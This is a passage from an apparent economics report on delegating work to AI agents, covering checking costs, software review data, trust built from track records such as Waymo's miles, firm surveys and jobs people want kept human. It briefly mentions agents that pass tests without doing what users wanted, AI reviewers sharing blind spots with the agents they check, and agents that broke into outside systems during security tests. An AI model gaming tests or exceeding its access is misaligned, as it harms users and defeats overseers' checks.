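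The formula assumes that the check catches every error. If it misses one wrong result in ten, and each missed error loses her the equivalent of L minutes, delegation with a 10-minute check takes 5 + 10 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × L), or 25.8 + 0.02 × L, minutes on average. Accepting results without looking at them takes 5 + 0.2 × L minutes on average.

| What she does | Average cost in minutes | Cheapest when an error that gets through costs |
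| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegates and doesn't check | 5 + 0.2 × L | less than 2 hours |
| Delegates and checks for 10 minutes | 25.8 + 0.02 × L | 2 to 28 hours |
| Does the task herself | 60 | more than 28 hours |

This assumes she never makes mistakes. If she gets one task in a hundred wrong, she should delegate as long as an error would set her back less than 57 hours. If she gets one in fifty wrong, she makes as many errors as remain in the agent's work after checking, so she should delegate however many hours an error would set her back.

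Costly errors can keep even very easy tasks in human hands, because delegating a short task saves little time but a mistake can still lose a lot of money. Suppose a bookkeeper whose time is worth $60 an hour takes two minutes to change a supplier's bank details. An agent could save her at most $2. If a wrong digit would send $10,000 to a stranger, using the agent unchecked is worthwhile only if it makes fewer than one extra error per 5,000 changes. She could check the number, but that takes about as long as typing it.

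### The ceiling set by the remaining human time

Delegation can multiply output per person by at most H divided by the human time that delegation takes. If the accountant spends 27 minutes delegating a 60-minute task, she can do up to 2.2 times as much as before. If a tenth of the human time remains, the limit is ten times. Where the law requires a qualified person to sign, the human time cannot fall to zero.

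A tenfold rise is much smaller than the 100-fold rise that the growth formula gives when people keep 10% of tasks and σ is 1/2. That formula lets extra output from delegated tasks make up for part of the shortage in the tasks people keep. Extra drafts do little to make up for a shortage of checking, because each set of accounts needs its own review.

Reaching the ceiling raises output per person once but doesn't keep it growing. For this source alone to raise output per person by 10% a year, the human time in each piece of work has to fall by 9% a year. For 30% growth, it has to fall by 23% a year.

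### Checking as the limit on growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the limit on growth for the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

One economic model compares the cost of having an AI do a task with the cost of checking the result. The cost of using the AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by her experience. That time is milliseconds for a coding error that stops a program from compiling, and years for a venture capital investment. The model counts the whole wait, even though the checker isn't working all that time, because she is responsible for the result until the outcome is known.

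Agents take over a task when they cost less than a person's wage. People check the result when checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay for it. Tasks then fall into four groups:

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agents are cheap** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Agents are expensive** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

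The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. As computing power grows, the first share approaches 100%, but the second depends on wages, experience and waiting times, so the gap widens. In the model, agents add to output only when people can check their work. Work that people can't check uses up resources and may do hidden damage. Growth then depends on how much work people can check, which Catalini and colleagues call "human verification bandwidth". This is their reply to Restrepo, in whose model the economy can grow as fast as computing power once AI does all the bottleneck work.

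The gap between the share of tasks agents can cheaply do and the share people can afford to check can understate the danger, as they point out, because it ignores how much the two groups overlap. If agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and only 30% are in both groups, the gap is 10 percentage points, but agents would be doing 30% of all tasks without an affordable check.

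A common remedy is to have a person review what agents do. Catalini and colleagues claim that this arrangement is unstable because delegation reduces the supply of good reviewers. For example, people learn to check accounts by preparing them. In the model, a profession's experience settles at the level where hours of practice offset the skill its members lose over time. If agents take half of those hours and nothing replaces them, experience eventually halves, and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. Simulated practice could fill the gap if someone pays for it.

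As early evidence, they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them. But a fall in employment doesn't show a loss of reviewing skill, and any such loss would take years to appear.

Reviewers may speed up their own replacement, since an expert who corrects an agent's work creates data that developers can use to train the agent's successor. Firms also have a reason to review too little, because a firm that skips checks keeps the savings while its customers or the public bear some of the losses.

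Catalini and colleagues don't estimate either cost from data. The gap widens in their model because they assume computing power makes agents cheaper but doesn't make human checking faster. They also assume unchecked work adds nothing to output, which is too strict. The accountant does best to accept results unchecked when an error costs less than two hours of her time, and four out of five of those results are right. Firms don't check all human work either. Checking should therefore hold back growth mainly in tasks where mistakes are expensive or take a long time to show.

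They write that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of human oversight would hold the economy back. It eventually would, but output per person could rise a hundredfold first.

### The evidence from software

Software is the best place to test these claims, because AI use is further along there than almost anywhere else and the records show who wrote and who checked each change. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the product.

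*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools in different months, the paper compares each person's output before and after starting, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

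The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, but some of the rise had causes other than AI. The main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18% from starting to use AI, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
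| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

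Careful human review therefore hit a limit, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. But output doubled because the company accepted changes with less human checking. Late in the period it also began approving some changes automatically.

Whether this was worthwhile depends on the errors that got through. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures are coarse, according to He and colleagues, because they miss outages, security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. Catalini and colleagues predict that the damage from unchecked work stays hidden for a long time. The flat results over ten months are consistent with that prediction, but also with the view that many of the old reviews were unnecessary.

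The company is also a favourable case because it doesn't cap AI spending and has many new projects. In projects that began before 2022, developers who started using AI raised their output by only 12% (not statistically significant), compared with 44% in newer projects. One possible reason is that changes to old code are harder to specify and check, but the newer projects also use more modern technology.

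Evidence from open-source software is mixed on whether AI-written code gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, and it later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people co-write with AI close without an explicit review.

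When people do review AI-written code, it may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took people 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

### From written code to finished software

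Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI in writing code carries through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how their output changed.

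The table adds up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. It shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage of production | Output compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
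| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The figure for lines of code probably exaggerates the gain, because agents tend to write wordy code. But the gains also shrink from commits onwards, where wordiness matters less. Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work at the later stages limits the gains from the earlier ones. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between earlier and later stages, slightly lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The estimates in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* imply that unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9% if human effort at every later stage stayed the same.

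Agents have already done better than that because they also do some of the later work, such as putting together pull requests. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the end of the process as AI improves.

The shortfall in releases can't be attributed to checking alone, because developers also have to decide what to build, coordinate with one another and judge when a product is ready. The elasticity comes from a simplified model fitted to the autocomplete results, and the estimate for releases leaves out any effect of agents that work alone.

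Part of the limit may lie with users rather than developers. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in those three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have time to find them. If users are the limit, making apps easier to check won't help.

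A 30% rise in releases per developer is still large by the standards of economic growth. Spread over ten years, it would add about 2.7 percentage points a year to software output growth. This boost would then end unless agents kept taking over more of the later stages.

### Ways to make checking cheaper

The obvious way to save human time is to have AI check AI's work, as the company that He and colleagues studied did for 84% of its pull requests. AI review costs little, and companies can do more of it by adding computing power. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI reviewer is likely to miss the same errors as the agent it reviews, particularly if both were trained on similar data.

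Adding AI reviewers achieves almost nothing if they all have the same blind spots. For example, if an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 2% of results are still wrong after the review. A second reviewer that catches 90% of the remaining errors cuts this to 0.2%. But if neither reviewer can detect half of the agent's errors, and each catches 90% of the other errors it sees, 11% of results are still wrong after the first review and 10.1% after the second. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots are a large problem but don't measure them. Reviewers from a different developer might share fewer blind spots, but they are trained on much of the same public text and code.

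AI can also speed up human review, for instance by pointing out the parts of a long document that deserve attention. Catalini and colleagues put much of their hope in tools like this, which condense what an agent did into something an expert can judge quickly. But the expert may miss whatever an AI-written summary leaves out.

Automated tests move some of the human work from checking to specifying, because they take almost no human time once someone has written them. They work well for software, where a program can run thousands of tests in minutes. But they catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. Catalini and colleagues describe code that passes every functional test but still has a security weakness deep in one of its components. An agent trained or instructed to pass tests may also find ways to pass them without doing what its user wanted.

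Machine-checked proofs take this furthest. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If the proof passes, a mathematician doesn't have to read it to know that it is valid. V is therefore close to zero, and p hardly matters because the agent can try again until a proof passes. Engineers can do the same for software if they can write down exactly what the program should do.

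The remaining human task is to state the theorem or requirement correctly, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. Most work has no formal statement to prove. Accounts can follow every accounting rule and still be based on a fake receipt.

Sampling suits large batches of similar work. An accountant with 1,000 invoices can check 100 at random and reject the batch if she finds too many errors, which cuts the checking time by 90%. This works when each mistake costs little, but it works badly for rare, expensive mistakes. To be 95% sure that fewer than one result in a thousand is wrong, she would have to check about 3,000 results and find no errors. If the developer then updates the AI model, she has to check a new sample.

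Insurance lets firms that could not survive a single large error delegate work they would otherwise have kept with people. The premium has to cover the average loss and the insurer's costs, so insurance doesn't make delegation worthwhile if it loses money on average. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, insurance and liability rules make firms willing to spend more on checking, because whoever pays for the damage has a reason to prevent it.

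An insurer also needs records of how often agents fail, which are scarce for new models, and it needs the failures to be mostly independent. If ten thousand client firms use the same model, one flaw could lead to ten thousand claims in the same week.

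## How trust in AI grows and shrinks with experience

An accountant who checks an agent's work and keeps finding nothing wrong will sooner or later stop checking it, and her firm may then let the agent act without asking her. How many good results they should see first depends mostly on how much harm a bad one would do.

### How long a good record has to be

Suppose an agent fails at a task with probability p each time, and the failures are independent. The chance of n results in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this falls below 5%, an agent that fails that often would be very unlikely to produce such a clean record, so we can rule out p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

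n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the failure rate after n results without a failure is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 results without a failure to support the claim that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 times. With one failure on its record, the agent needs about 4,700 results to support the same claim, and with two failures it needs about 6,300.

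The numbers below are illustrations for a single small firm.

| Task | How often it comes up | Failure rate the firm can accept | Clean results needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting receipts | 100 a day | 1 in 50 | 150 | 2 days |
| Reconciling a bank account | 50 a month | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2.5 years |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 10 a week | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 29 years |

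Trust in AI builds within days for frequent, low-stakes tasks but takes most of a career for rare, high-stakes ones. AI's track record also grows only if someone checks the results, and checking 1,500 reconciliations at ten minutes each takes 250 hours.

The count starts again with each new model, so the firm may never finish it. If a new version comes out every six months, the firm sees only 260 changes of bank details per version, which is enough to show that the agent fails less than about once in 87 times. If a thousand such firms using the same model pooled their records, they would collect 15,000 changes in a week and a half, provided that they checked their results and reported their failures.

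The rule of three also assumes that the track record is the only evidence. A firm trusts a new bookkeeper to change bank details without first watching her do it 15,000 times, because it relies on her qualifications and references and expects her to stop and ask if something looks odd. Tests and experience with similar tasks could provide such evidence about an AI agent, but it is much less clear how well they predict its behaviour on the task itself.

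### The miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars are the best-documented case, because American companies must report their crashes and there are good statistics on human drivers. The difficulty of showing that they are safe was clear well before they were common. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013.

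| What the miles would show | Miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| Injuries no more common than with human drivers, if the cars injure nobody | 3.9 million |
| Deaths no more common than with human drivers, if the cars have no fatal crash | 275 million |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as for human drivers | 8.8 billion |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving before offering them to the public. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

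Some places let self-driving cars carry passengers before the cars had been proven safe, and the passenger service produced the miles needed to judge their safety. Google's project became Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. Waymo's first 10 million miles on public roads took ten years and the next 10 million took one, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. By June 2026, Waymo (2026) was reporting more than 4 million miles a week.

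Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The fleet probably passed 275 million about a week later. But that distance is enough to settle the matter only if the fleet has had no fatal crash, and Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. At 4 million miles a week, driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 years.

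The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This 95% reduction implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is very probably less than a sixth of the human rate, if the human benchmark is right. There were 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

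Waymo chose the method, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

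Both comparisons cover only the places where Waymo drives. As Quartz (2026) notes, Waymo's cars keep to city roads that the company has already mapped, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. A good record in Phoenix is some evidence of how safely the cars would drive in Boston in January, but weaker evidence than 271 million miles driven in those conditions would be.

In October, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Growth has been fast, but Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week and Americans drive nearly 3 trillion a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 14,000. Even that overstates how much travel people have delegated, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to state regulator data in Hubbard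 (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Lack of trust is only one reason for the small share, since Waymo also has to buy cars and map cities.

### Riders and everyone else

In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, and 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Of those who had, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Among all adults, 71% would be uncomfortable.

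Some of the gap must arise because nervous people mostly don't ride in driverless cars. A survey by Cox Automotive, which provides services to the car trade, avoids part of this problem by asking riders whether their view had changed. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% thought better of the cars after riding in one, though these were people willing to try.

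Cox's sample looks unusually keen on robotaxis. Its survey found that 18% of Americans had used one, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. That is more than three times Pew's figure, and it is hard to reconcile with a survey in Los Angeles County, where Waymo has driven 67 million miles. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents there and found that only 5% had recently used a robotaxi service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

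A rider's growing confidence has little to do with the safety evidence. Someone who takes a thousand five-mile rides without incident has seen 5,000 safe miles. By the rule of three, she can rule out injury crash rates above about one per 1,700 miles, but human drivers have about one per 265,000 miles by Waymo's benchmark. A driver much worse than average would probably also have given her a thousand rides without incident. She has learned that the car brakes smoothly and finds her address, which seems to be enough for many people to trust it. If so, trust can grow much faster than the rule of three would justify, even in a system that doesn't deserve it.

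People who haven't ridden in a driverless car may want more than its safety record can show. In the Cox survey, 64% of them wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. A lower price helps only somewhat. HeadTopics' *Poll* describes a Liaison Strategies poll in Toronto in which 71% chose a car with a driver and 15% chose Waymo when both cost $20 and arrived at the same time. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, its share rose to 27%. Waymo had only begun testing in the city that October, so hardly any respondents can have been choosing from experience.

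Attitudes also differ a lot between countries that have seen equally little of the technology. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a YouGov poll in which 43% of Singaporeans but only 20% of Britons would feel comfortable riding in a driverless car. Over 60% of the Britons expected the cars to be bad for jobs, a bigger worry for them than safety.

### Why a good record doesn't open every city

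The United States has no national safety law for driverless cars, so states and cities decide whether to allow them. Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026) ("The United States wants to regulate robotaxis") describes how their rules differ. Nevada allowed driverless cars in 2011, years before anyone could offer a robotaxi service, while New York, Chicago and Washington had not legalised them by October 2026.

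| City | What happened in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| London | The transport authority granted licences in August |
| San Diego | Waymo opened to passengers in September; the council wants to keep it out of the airport |
| Minneapolis | The council voted to require a paid human monitor in every car; the mayor vetoed it |
| Washington, D.C. | A council committee rejected a bill to allow the service from 2028 |
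| New York | The governor dropped a plan for driverless pilots elsewhere in the state; the city stayed closed |

The Minneapolis City Council voted 7 to 5 to override the mayor's veto of a driverless vehicle ordinance, but that was not enough votes, as CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports. Waymo called the ordinance's monitor rule a ban in practice, and economically it would be one, because a robotaxi with a paid monitor needs as many workers as a taxi.

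The Washington vote comes closest to testing what a good safety record can achieve. The bill would have capped each company at 200 cars and the city at 800. Waymo had already tested there with human drivers for more than two years, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. The bill failed on a 3–3 tie. Ibrahim, in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, argues that council members acknowledged the safety evidence and that fear for existing jobs decided the vote. This largely fits Zachary Parker, who said he supported bringing in the cars but worried about the workers who would lose out. It fits Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, less clearly, because she said the technology was still in its test phase. Opponents also pointed to motorcades and protests, which are common in Washington but rare in Phoenix. That objection has some merit, because crash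 figures vary so much between cities.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her plan for self-driving cars in February after opposition from unions, safety advocates and a drivers' guild that Uber backs, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*. Another 275 million clean miles would do little to persuade voters or politicians who object to the loss of drivers' jobs, because cars that drive better threaten more of those jobs.

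### One visible error

After Waymo's cars killed animals in San Francisco, residents protested, and a city supervisor asked California's lawmakers to let local people vote on whether the cars could operate there. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports this alongside the crash figures, which did not persuade critics who had seen news of the deaths.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

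It can be reasonable to lose trust in an AI agent more sharply than in a person who makes the same mistake. A bookkeeper's mistake is evidence about that bookkeeper, while a model's mistake matters to every firm that uses the model, because all the copies are likely to share the flaw. This does not justify preferring a forecaster with a worse record.

By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, when they believed the advice came from an algorithm rather than from people. They hadn't watched the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference from Dietvorst's result if people start out fairly trusting and then lose much of that trust when they see mistakes. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than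 laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. That is a bad sign for delegation in the professions, where experts decide which tasks to hand over.

Letting people change the output restores much of their trust. In a follow-up published in 2018, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment they were allowed hardly mattered. This gives firms an easy way to win over reluctant staff, but it limits the gain in growth, because an accountant who adjusts every set of accounts a little, mainly to feel in control, still spends time on every set.

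*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Xin Qin, Xiang Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when they thought that it was more capable than a person and that the decision did not need to account for individual circumstances. Otherwise they preferred a person, by about half a standard deviation. A good record can convince people that AI is capable, but it will not persuade a patient who wants a doctor to treat her as an individual.

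### How users give a coding agent more freedom

Surveys show what people say about trusting AI, and laboratory experiments show what they do when the stakes are small. Anthropic has measured what users of its coding agent, Claude Code, allow it to do in practice. By default the agent must ask before each action, but users can turn this requirement off.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the longest turns, meaning the stretches that the agent works before handing back to the user, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These are the longest one in a thousand. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, which also gives the figures by experience:

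| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of automatic approval for every action | about 20% | over 40% |
| Rate at which users interrupt the agent | 5% | about 9% |

"New" means fewer than 50 sessions for approvals and about 10 for interruptions. Users with 750 sessions or more have the highest approval rates.

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. A user who approves every action can reject a bad one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, she has to step in when it goes wrong. She has moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, as a manager does with a junior employee after a year of working together. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that these users interrupt more when something seems unusual. This saves time, but the user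 is still supervising, so the delegation is only partial.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic says this suggests that the models could already do more than users allowed. The company writes of "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that some users may simply have got round to changing the default settings.

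Selection is a bigger worry. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it that often. Some of the rise from 20% to 40% therefore reflects who kept using the agent, and the approval curve doesn't show how much comes from individuals changing their habits.

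These users also switch off approvals long before they have strong statistical evidence that the agent is reliable. By the rule of three, 50 sessions without a failure show only that the agent's failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Switching off approvals this early makes sense for programmers, who can usually undo a bad change in minutes, but much less sense for someone whose agent sends payments.

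### What firms let agents do

Firms are more cautious than individual programmers, though how much more depends heavily on the survey question. In May 2026, PYMNTS, a trade publisher that covers payments, surveyed 60 technology executives at American wholesalers, retailers and construction firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. PYMNTS's November study of large American companies, *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*, found that 89% used agents but 78% would limit them to reading company directories.

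The Russian trade publication Sostav reports the results of a survey of over 1,300 executives in 25 countries by Tata Consultancy Services, which sells AI projects. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of its own readers and panel members.

| Who answered | What their firms permit | Share |
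| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 executives at large US goods firms, May | Full autonomous action by agents | 0% |
| Over 1,300 executives in 25 countries | Agents take decisions in several business functions without a person's approval | 10% |
| Large US companies, November | Agents complete tasks, with approval or alone (what firms would allow) | 20% |
| VentureBeat respondents whose firms deploy agents, August | Certain low-risk agents or changes go live without human review | 32% |

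The rise from 0% in May to 20% in November is not good evidence of growing trust, because the November figure includes tasks that a person approves and covers a different group of companies. The VentureBeat question sets the lowest bar, since a firm counts if it lets one harmless agent publish one kind of change. Even so, two thirds of firms with agents had not done this.

### Did the summer's incidents scare firms?

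In July 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. VentureBeat ran one survey before much of that news and another after it. In July, 75% of respondents at firms with agents either let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were building towards it within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

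The evidence that the incidents caused the 19-point fall is thin. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms with agents. If both surveys had used random samples, and July's was of similar size, chance would rarely produce a fall that large. But both took whoever chose to answer, and the two groups were separate, so the fall may reflect differences in who responded.

Plumb considers the rise in final purchasing decision-makers from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were more permissive than other respondents in both months. Based on July's numbers, having more of them should have raised the overall share by about two points. Among decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

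Other differences between the samples could explain the fall, though. In the same month, the share using OpenAI's own tools for evaluating agents rose from 31% to 59%. Companies don't usually adopt software that fast, so a different set of companies probably answered in August, with different tools and perhaps different rules for agents. I think this explains a good part of the fall, and the incidents may explain some of the rest. Plumb doesn't identify the cause and rules out only one, a widely read essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calling for slower AI development, which wasn't published until September.

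Firms also had their own reasons for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one AI agent or feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Such a failure can lead a manager to want a person to approve the next change, even without news of a break-in elsewhere.

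## Work that people want people to do

Some people don't delegate a task to AI because they fear it will do the work badly, and others because they think a person ought to do it. Concerns about quality delay delegation until AI improves. Better agents would remove most of the worries that make a manager insist on approving every change, for example. But they would not change the mind of a family that wants a person to sit with a dying grandfather. Objections on principle like this one can keep a task with people permanently, which adds to f, the share of tasks that stay with people.

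### How to tell the two objections apart

A rough test is whether customers would mind finding out afterwards that a machine did the work. A client who learns that an AI agent reconciled her accounts has lost nothing if the accounts are right. Football fans who learned that the striker was a robot would want their money back, however good the match was, because they paid to see what a person can do.

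Some of the value of care also depends on a person providing it. When someone visits a lonely patient, part of the comfort comes from the patient knowing that the visitor gave up time she could have spent elsewhere, which an AI companion can't do. A judge's ruling has value apart from being correct, because the losing side has to live with it. People may accept a harsh ruling more readily from someone who lives under the same laws and has to answer for the decision.

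The part of a job that people want a person to do is usually much smaller than the whole job. Besides playing matches, a football club sells tickets, mows the pitch and edits highlights, and a court spends many hours looking up precedents. People could delegate nearly all of this supporting work to AI and still get the match or the ruling they wanted.

Some objections to AI could be about the quality of its work or about its not being human. A patient who says that an AI therapist can't understand her may mean that its advice would be worse, or that she doesn't want to be understood by a machine. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites research in which AI agents were less effective than people at debt collection calls. The AI may have negotiated badly, or borrowers may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, in which case a more fluent AI wouldn't collect much more.

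### Jobs that people would keep human even if AI were better

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to AI's current performance and cost from objections to automation itself. They asked 2,357 Americans to judge a sample of 940 occupations, first with today's AI in mind and then imagining an AI that did the job better than people and cost less. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The newsletter AI Fire describes this as majority support for full automation, and adds that about 12% of jobs are off limits however good AI gets.

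| What Americans think of AI taking over the job | Share of occupations |
| --- | --- |
| Support it with today's AI | 30% |
| Support it only if AI is better and cheaper | 28% |
| Don't support it even then, but don't rule it out on principle | about 30% |
| Rule it out however good AI gets | about 12% |

Clergy, childcare workers and therapists are in the bottom row, and AI Fire adds judges. At the other extreme, people would already accept automating the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, but the technology isn't ready. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that 94 to 96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work.

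The list of jobs is less reliable than the totals. Market Designer's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) quotes the paper's abstract, which gives 23,570 ratings, or ten occupations per person and about 25 people per occupation. If exactly half the public favoured automating a job, a sample of 25 would often show 40% or 60% in favour.

A more basic problem is that respondents may not believe the AI would be better. Someone who can't imagine a machine being good with toddlers may still object because she doubts its quality, but Friis and Riley would count her objection as one of principle, which would make the 12% figure too high.

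Majority opinion is also a poor guide to what the minority would buy. If 40% of people would accept an AI therapist, the idea lacks majority support, but those 40% can still use one unless voters ban it.

### Tasks that people want to keep for themselves

Workers sometimes want to keep a task because they enjoy it or fear for their jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated how much they would want an AI to do each of their tasks if it could do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Their ratings cover 844 tasks.

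The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks and 2 or lower for 6.2%. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker in that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added "No content creation". Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly thought their continuous involvement was essential.

Workers also talked about AI in recorded interviews, and 28% of them expressed fears or other negative feelings. Combining that figure with the reasons they gave shows how common each worry was among all the workers:

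| Main worry | Share of worried workers | Share of all workers |
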